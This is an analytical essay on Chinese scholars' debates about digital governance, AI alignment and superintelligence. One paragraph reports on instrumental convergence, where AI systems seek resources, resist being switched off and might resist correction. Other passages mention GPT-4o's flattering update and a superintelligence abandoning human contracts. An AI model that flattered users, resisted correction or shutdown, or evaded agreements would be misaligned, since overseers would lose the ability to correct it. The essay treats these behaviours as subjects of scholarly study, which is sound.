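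Lan and colleagues defend technocracy on different grounds, using the Confucian "rule of virtue", under which able and virtuous people should govern and their policies should improve the morals of society. They are answering critics who call technocracy antidemocratic because experts decide without the public, and dehumanizing because experts reduce people's values to technical and material ones. These critics also say that technical experts overlook social complexity and bend to political and business interests.

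The authors answer the charge about democracy by arguing that people are born with the same potential for goodness but develop it to different degrees, so they should not all have equal power to decide. They add that good leaders still attend to public needs. They borrow the idea of "self-restriction" from Mou Zongsan, a twentieth-century Confucian philosopher, who held that virtuous leaders should refrain from imposing their own view of the good life. They answer the charge of dehumanization by arguing that Confucians put subsistence and social welfare before civil and political rights, and that a good technocrat builds moral values into technology. They would prefer a virtuous leader with modest technical skill to a brilliant one without virtue.

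Lan and colleagues rely on long careers to deal with the experts' blind spots and interests. Ideally, Chinese leaders start as front-line technical workers and pass many rounds of tests by supervisors and peers. Qin Zhu's interviews with Chinese engineers give this some support, since some companies ask an engineer's colleagues about his or her character before considering technical ability. But Lan and colleagues concede that colleagues may flatter the boss's favourite, that the system works best at lower levels, and that political interests can distort promotion near the top. Five years earlier, Liu had dismissed a similar picture by the political theorist Daniel A. Bell as unrealistic because connections and loyalty count for so much. In *Author's Response*, Bell (2026) restates the ideal as a system that should select officials of superior ability and virtue.

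Self-restriction is a good quality in a ruler, but the public cannot enforce it. The official who ordered the red codes in Zhengzhou held a senior post and had presumably passed the tests required to reach it. Lan and colleagues give a better example of restraint in their account of German nuclear policy, where activists and dissenting experts challenged and finally defeated the pro-nuclear technocrats. Lan and colleagues also leave open whether technocrats' right to rule comes from the people or from their own efficiency.

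### Governing or manipulating

The Confucian defence makes it harder to distinguish governing from manipulating, as Liu and Tan want to do. If policies should improve people's morals, a score that rewards volunteering looks like good government, and Suzhou's officials could have defended it on those grounds.

Liu and Tan say that digital governance becomes manipulation when it exceeds its proper limits and violates basic rights. The limits depend on both aims and means, and officials can judge them only in context, calmly and cautiously. As a firmer criterion, they say that government normally deals with groups or statistical populations, not the exact behaviour of individuals. The health codes fail this criterion because they gave each person a colour. But Liu and Tan abandon it in their conclusion, where they count moderate control and the reshaping of individual behaviour as normal digital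 governance.

Context can also make officials harsher. Chuncheng Liu interviewed a journalist who had been living near Wuhan and got a green code after a month in quarantine. Local staff told him that "big data" had produced the colour but local policy would decide whether he could go out, and they kept him at home for two more weeks. They followed a recommendation of limited technical governance when they refused to treat a calculation as truth, and the journalist was worse off as a result.

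Context also doesn't settle what to do when the aim is good but the means are intrusive. Liu and Tan discuss an American company's chatbot that analyses employees' language for signs of sexual harassment. They worry that such "emotional AI" lets employers profit from workers' feelings, but they defer the full argument. The safeguards that Shen and Wang propose for health codes would help more here. They can be used to check whether the people affected knew the rules, whether the operator collected only the data it needed for its stated purpose, and whether people could appeal to someone with the power to correct a mistake. Zhengzhou's red codes fail all three tests, and none of the tests requires guessing the officials' motives.

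Liu and Tan answer critics who fear total control by arguing that digital government carries a risk of totalitarianism but does not have to end there, because its direction remains open. The winding down of the health codes, some months before their paper appeared, partly supports them. The central government sharply reduced the use of the codes at the end of 2022, and on 13 December operators shut down the separate travel code and deleted its data. But Shen and Wang also report that several places turned their health codes into general passes for public services. Beijing merged its code into a new app called Jingtong and let residents choose whether to transfer their identity data. That choice fits Liu's hope for a government that uses technology and keeps it under control, if residents who refuse can still get the same services.

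## Limited AI, superintelligence and alignment

A health code did one job, and after two years officials and residents knew what it was good for. But Liu thinks people have to decide how far to develop AI before they know what it will become, and his own answer has changed over time.

### The new veil of ignorance

In the talk that Mana translated, Liu says people face a "new veil of ignorance" about AI. They cannot foresee its form or abilities, how it will live alongside them, or whether it will tend toward good or evil. He compares them to a blind man feeling an elephant that has some intelligence and independence. He also borrows the American philosopher Don Ihde's idea of an "alterity relation", in which people deal with a device as though it were another being. As machines grow more capable, they come close to being a complete "other". Liu thinks the unclear nature of this relationship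 encourages many utopian ideas about the future of machines.

The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, whom Liu does not name. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. Anyone who might turn out to be poor has a reason to want rules that protect the poor, so ignorance makes the choice fair. Liu explains the idea in much the same way, but in his version the people behind the veil also meet to end violence and barbarity, which is closer to Thomas Hobbes.

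Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people lose what they know about themselves but keep general knowledge of economics and psychology, whereas Liu's people lack the general knowledge but still know who they are. The owner of a chip factory knows that she will profit if AI grows quickly, and a translator knows that he may lose his work. Liu's veil therefore describes a difficulty but does not make the choice any fairer, because people remain as partial to their own interests as before.

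Rawls could still help Liu with the choice itself. He thought people behind the veil should pick the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad. He argued that this rule makes sense when nobody can reliably estimate the odds of the outcomes, when some options could have intolerable outcomes, and when people care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. Superintelligence meets the first two conditions if Liu is right that developing alongside machines could end in human extinction. It may not meet the third, because someone with an incurable disease cares a lot about what a more capable AI might discover. So Rawls's rule supports caution about superintelligence but doesn't settle the matter. The rule gives almost no reason to avoid software that reads X-rays, since a hospital can survive that software's worst mistakes.

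The Collingridge dilemma suggests that if people wait until a technology's effects are clear, controlling it will be expensive. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse cheaply if they prove wrong. A hospital that followed this advice would keep some doctors who can read scans without the software. Liu does not discuss Collingridge in the talk, but his later call for limited AI makes most sense as a preference for reversible decisions. Keeping those doctors costs money, and a rival hospital that dismissed its radiologists would be cheaper to run as long as nothing went wrong.

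### The appeals against ChatGPT

In August 2023, Liu and Tan dismissed as determinist the appeals on foreign social media for a ban on the "disorderly expansion" of ChatGPT. They did not identify these appeals, but they cited a newspaper article by Duan Weiwen about the best-known one, a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organization concerned with the risks of advanced technology. The letter's signatories asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

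If Liu and Tan had this letter in mind, they misjudged it. The signatories wanted researchers to put more effort into making existing systems safe and accurate, which is an attempt to steer the technology. Liu and Tan also object to keeping such tools out of government, which the signatories did not ask for. A city could have kept using ChatGPT to answer residents' questions while OpenAI paused work on its successor.

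They object even though they consider the technology important. In the same paper they expect it to replace most of the work in every industry, and they warn that the resulting unemployment could lead to excessive governance and resistance unless governments design institutions for it in advance.

### Whose values, and whose responsibility?

Early in 2024 Liu turned to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. He published an article in the newspaper 社会科学报 (Social Sciences Weekly) titled 什么是“AI对齐”？有必要吗？ ("What is 'AI alignment'? Is it necessary?"). An AI engineer who blogs as minogame replied in *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*. The post opens with a summary and critique by GPT-4, so the passages that the engineer discusses personally are a more reliable guide to what Liu wrote.

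Philosophers have long debated whom a self-driving car should hit if it cannot avoid hitting someone. Liu thinks it could choose at random or simply brake, and that what matters is for someone to take responsibility for the accident. This is sensible for rare emergencies. But when a car passes a cyclist, a wider gap for the cyclist may mean a narrower one for oncoming traffic. The car's makers cannot leave that to chance, so they still have to decide how much each person's safety counts.

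minogame agrees that somebody must be responsible, but would not blame developers heavily once they have made an effort to align their models. An insurance fund would pay for the harm, with money from the state and from those who profit from AI. Victims might get compensation sooner that way than through the courts. Developers would also have less reason to be careful, unless the fund charged more to those with bad records.

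Liu's other main point is that people must make the rules. Otherwise, he fears, they will have to live by the rules of machines. An applicant who rewrites her CV to get past screening software is already doing this in a small way. minogame accepts the principle but worries more about the people who write the rules, since confused regulators can do damage long before any machine does. minogame also expects public authorities to speed up people's adaptation to machines, as censors and schools adjust to language models and everyone else has to adjust to those institutions.

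Others in China share the worry. Sun and Wang (2026), in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, call it "reverse value alignment". They describe a slide that begins with deception about values, continues as people surrender authority, and ends in a kind of colonization of people by AI. They propose treating people and AI as two subjects in balance. Liu could hardly accept this, because an AI of equal standing would have a claim to help write the rules. In the Mana talk, he says that robots should not be treated merely as machines, but he insists that people keep the upper hand.

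According to GPT-4's summary, Liu also objects that human values differ and change, which leaves AI without a fixed target. A machine summary is poor evidence of his wording, but the objection is common and would matter whoever made it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, first separates several possible targets, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. If a smoker who wants to quit tells an assistant to order cigarettes, his instruction conflicts with his interests. Gabriel then argues that alignment requires fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse, not the one true morality. He considers Rawls's veil of ignorance as one way to find such principles. Liu borrowed the veil to describe people's ignorance about AI, but it may also help to answer the objection about differing values.

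Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). Participants played a wood-gathering game in which some players had better land than others, and they chose how an AI assistant should help the group. Those who did not know which position they would have were more likely to choose to help the worst-off player first. This is encouraging, though people may be less generous when their jobs are at stake than they are in a game. Agreement on how to share also does not settle how an AI system should answer a question about abortion.

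In *人工智能价值对齐的目标：自然正义* ("The goal of AI value alignment: natural justice"), the Chinese philosophers Gan and Peng (2026) look for values that all humanity could accept, and arrive at a rule of reciprocity. An AI system would cooperate at first, then reward or punish others for their conduct, and make amends whenever it had cheated. This rule suits traders better than care robots, because a patient may be unable to return a favour or punish neglect.

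Xu Yingjin, in *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The philosophical challenge of the alignment problem to DeepSeek"), accepts that groups hold different values and wants AI to preserve harmless differences while removing harmful prejudice. He defines a prejudice as a prior belief that someone keeps despite striking counterexamples. He thinks large language models cannot distinguish prejudice from harmless differences, but that a different kind of AI could. His definition works well for a belief such as "women cannot drive" but is less useful for one such as "children should support their parents", which no fact could refute.

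Even if people agreed on principles, engineers would still have to get AI systems to follow them. minogame accepts one point from GPT-4's critique of Liu, that alignment is a continuous process, and expects even its definition to need revising after a few new versions. Continual correction is a good reply to the complaint that values change, but it depends on people noticing errors and the system letting them fix it. Yan Hongxiu, one of Liu's co-authors on *Technology Is Sick, But I Have No Cure*, spoke in 2025 about ways alignment can fail. One is "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as more resources or protection against being switched off. A system that behaved like this might resist correction, so continual correction is a more convincing reply for present-day chatbots than for superintelligence.

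### Is superintelligence a fantasy?

Later in 2024, Liu turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Liu (2024), in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of artificial general intelligence"), finds that technical experts have no shared definition or measure of it. He calls this a "nominalist dilemma", in which people use a name without agreeing on what it refers to. Promoters exaggerate what AGI will do, which has helped the industry grow but also caused problems. Scholars in the humanities use predictions about AGI to examine its risks. He advises policymakers to weigh what both groups say carefully and find a path that suits China.

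His remarks at the Shanghai Forum in April 2025, as reported in Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity’s Future* (2025), were blunter. He called superintelligence research a "dangerous fantasy" and said that relying on AGI, itself an unsolved problem, to solve existing problems was "like extinguishing fire with gunpowder". In the reporter's paraphrase, he dismissed AGI as a marketing ploy by technology firms that face few restrictions, and said that AI which resembles people too closely spreads anxiety and terror. He wanted "limited growth" instead, with a focus on controllable applications that serve people.

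These criticisms are in tension, since gunpowder is dangerous because it works, whereas a marketing ploy may have no working technology behind it. Liu could reconcile them by saying that the sales talk is itself dangerous, because a government that believes it may put off dealing with climate change or an ageing population while it waits for a machine to help. But scepticism about the companies' claims could meet that danger without any limits on AI, so to justify limits he needs to treat the machines themselves as potentially dangerous.

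Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University, who chaired the session and is another of Liu's co-authors, does take them seriously. He told the forum that people should treat superintelligence as "a tangible reality", not as something imaginary or merely an object of anxiety. Yang (2026), in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the resolution of ontological problems"), grants that scholars who call superintelligence a new kind of talk have noticed a real harm in media stories, but he thinks dwelling on this leads the debate astray. He does not name Liu in the abstract, but his description of these scholars fits Liu.

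Yang's advice can be useful before superintelligence exists, because if people can shape a technology only while they know little about it, they have to prepare before it arrives. Yang has already begun comparing possible responses to catastrophic risk, including "superalignment", the attempt to align AI that is more capable than people. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, thinks superalignment has a solid logical foundation. His case is weaker where it depends on knowing what superintelligence will be like. Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, argues that AI develops through ruptures rather than smooth transitions between stages. If so, experience with today's systems may be a poor guide to the next ones.

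Liu, Yan and Duan Weiwen were expert advisers to *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the Fudan report that Yang's team published for the World AI Conference in July 2026. Liu is not one of its writers, and much of it conflicts with his views. Yang and colleagues criticize the "short-termism" of viewing AI as a tool and propose that people and intelligent machines make ethical contracts. Software would monitor for ethical friction and suspend a conflict until people had discussed it and decided. Liu would probably welcome the final human decision. He has more reason to doubt the contract, because Yang and colleagues observe that a state may leave an agreement made under pressure once it becomes strong enough. They hope that a contract aimed at a better life will last longer, but a superintelligent machine would also be strong enough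 to leave.

One of their cases supports Liu better than it supports them. In the Chinese edition they describe a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini and died by suicide about two months later. His father has sued Google. They present the case as a new kind of risk that grows within a relationship and that older risk assessments miss. But Gemini was an ordinary commercial product, not a superintelligence. Liu's warning against AI that resembles people too closely applies to it directly, and a regulator could act on it now by restricting chatbots that pose as lovers.

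### What "limited" would mean

In 2023 Liu opposed blocking ChatGPT, and in 2025 he wanted AI to grow only within limits. The first position concerned government use of an existing tool and the second concerned research into machines that would surpass people, though he may also have changed his mind. The most consistent reading is that Liu wants governments to use AI where it makes them more efficient, companies to build systems people can correct or withdraw, and nobody to try to build superintelligence. On this reading, refusing to build superintelligence is part of steering technology, which Liu prefers to forbidding it, and his position resembles his limited technical governance.

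This reading does not justify the criticism of the appeals. The 2023 signatories also accepted existing systems and wanted to hold back more powerful ones, so Liu's later position is close to the one he and Tan dismissed. His position is even closer to the October 2025 statement, whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. More than 130,000 people had signed that statement by February 2026, according to Yang and colleagues.

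On this reading, Liu would limit AI by its applications, but a company can sell the same general model as a tutor, a programmer and a research assistant. Improving the model as a tutor may also make it a more powerful research assistant. An effective limit would have to restrict the underlying model's abilities or the computing power used to train it, and Liu has not proposed such a limit.

AI's progress since the Shanghai talk counts against the charge that AGI is only marketing. In July 2025, three months after the talk, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them. A company whose models can do this has something real to sell. Liu underestimated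 the technology, and so did minogame, who had expected models of the existing kind only to look as if they could reason. Liu's complaint about definitions still holds, because a machine can prove theorems without matching people at everything else, and companies can still exaggerate.

Companies sometimes hold back their own technology, too. In April 2025, the month of Liu's talk, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the update and restored an earlier version. It explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had relied too much on short-term user feedback.

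OpenAI's withdrawal of the update gives some support to Liu's claim that people can choose restraint even under strong competition. It also weakens the contrast he and Tan drew between blocking a technology and deciding its direction, since OpenAI withdrew the update to change how the model behaved. But only one company had to act, and it gave up little by returning to a version it already had. The limits Liu wants would require many companies to give up a goal permanently.
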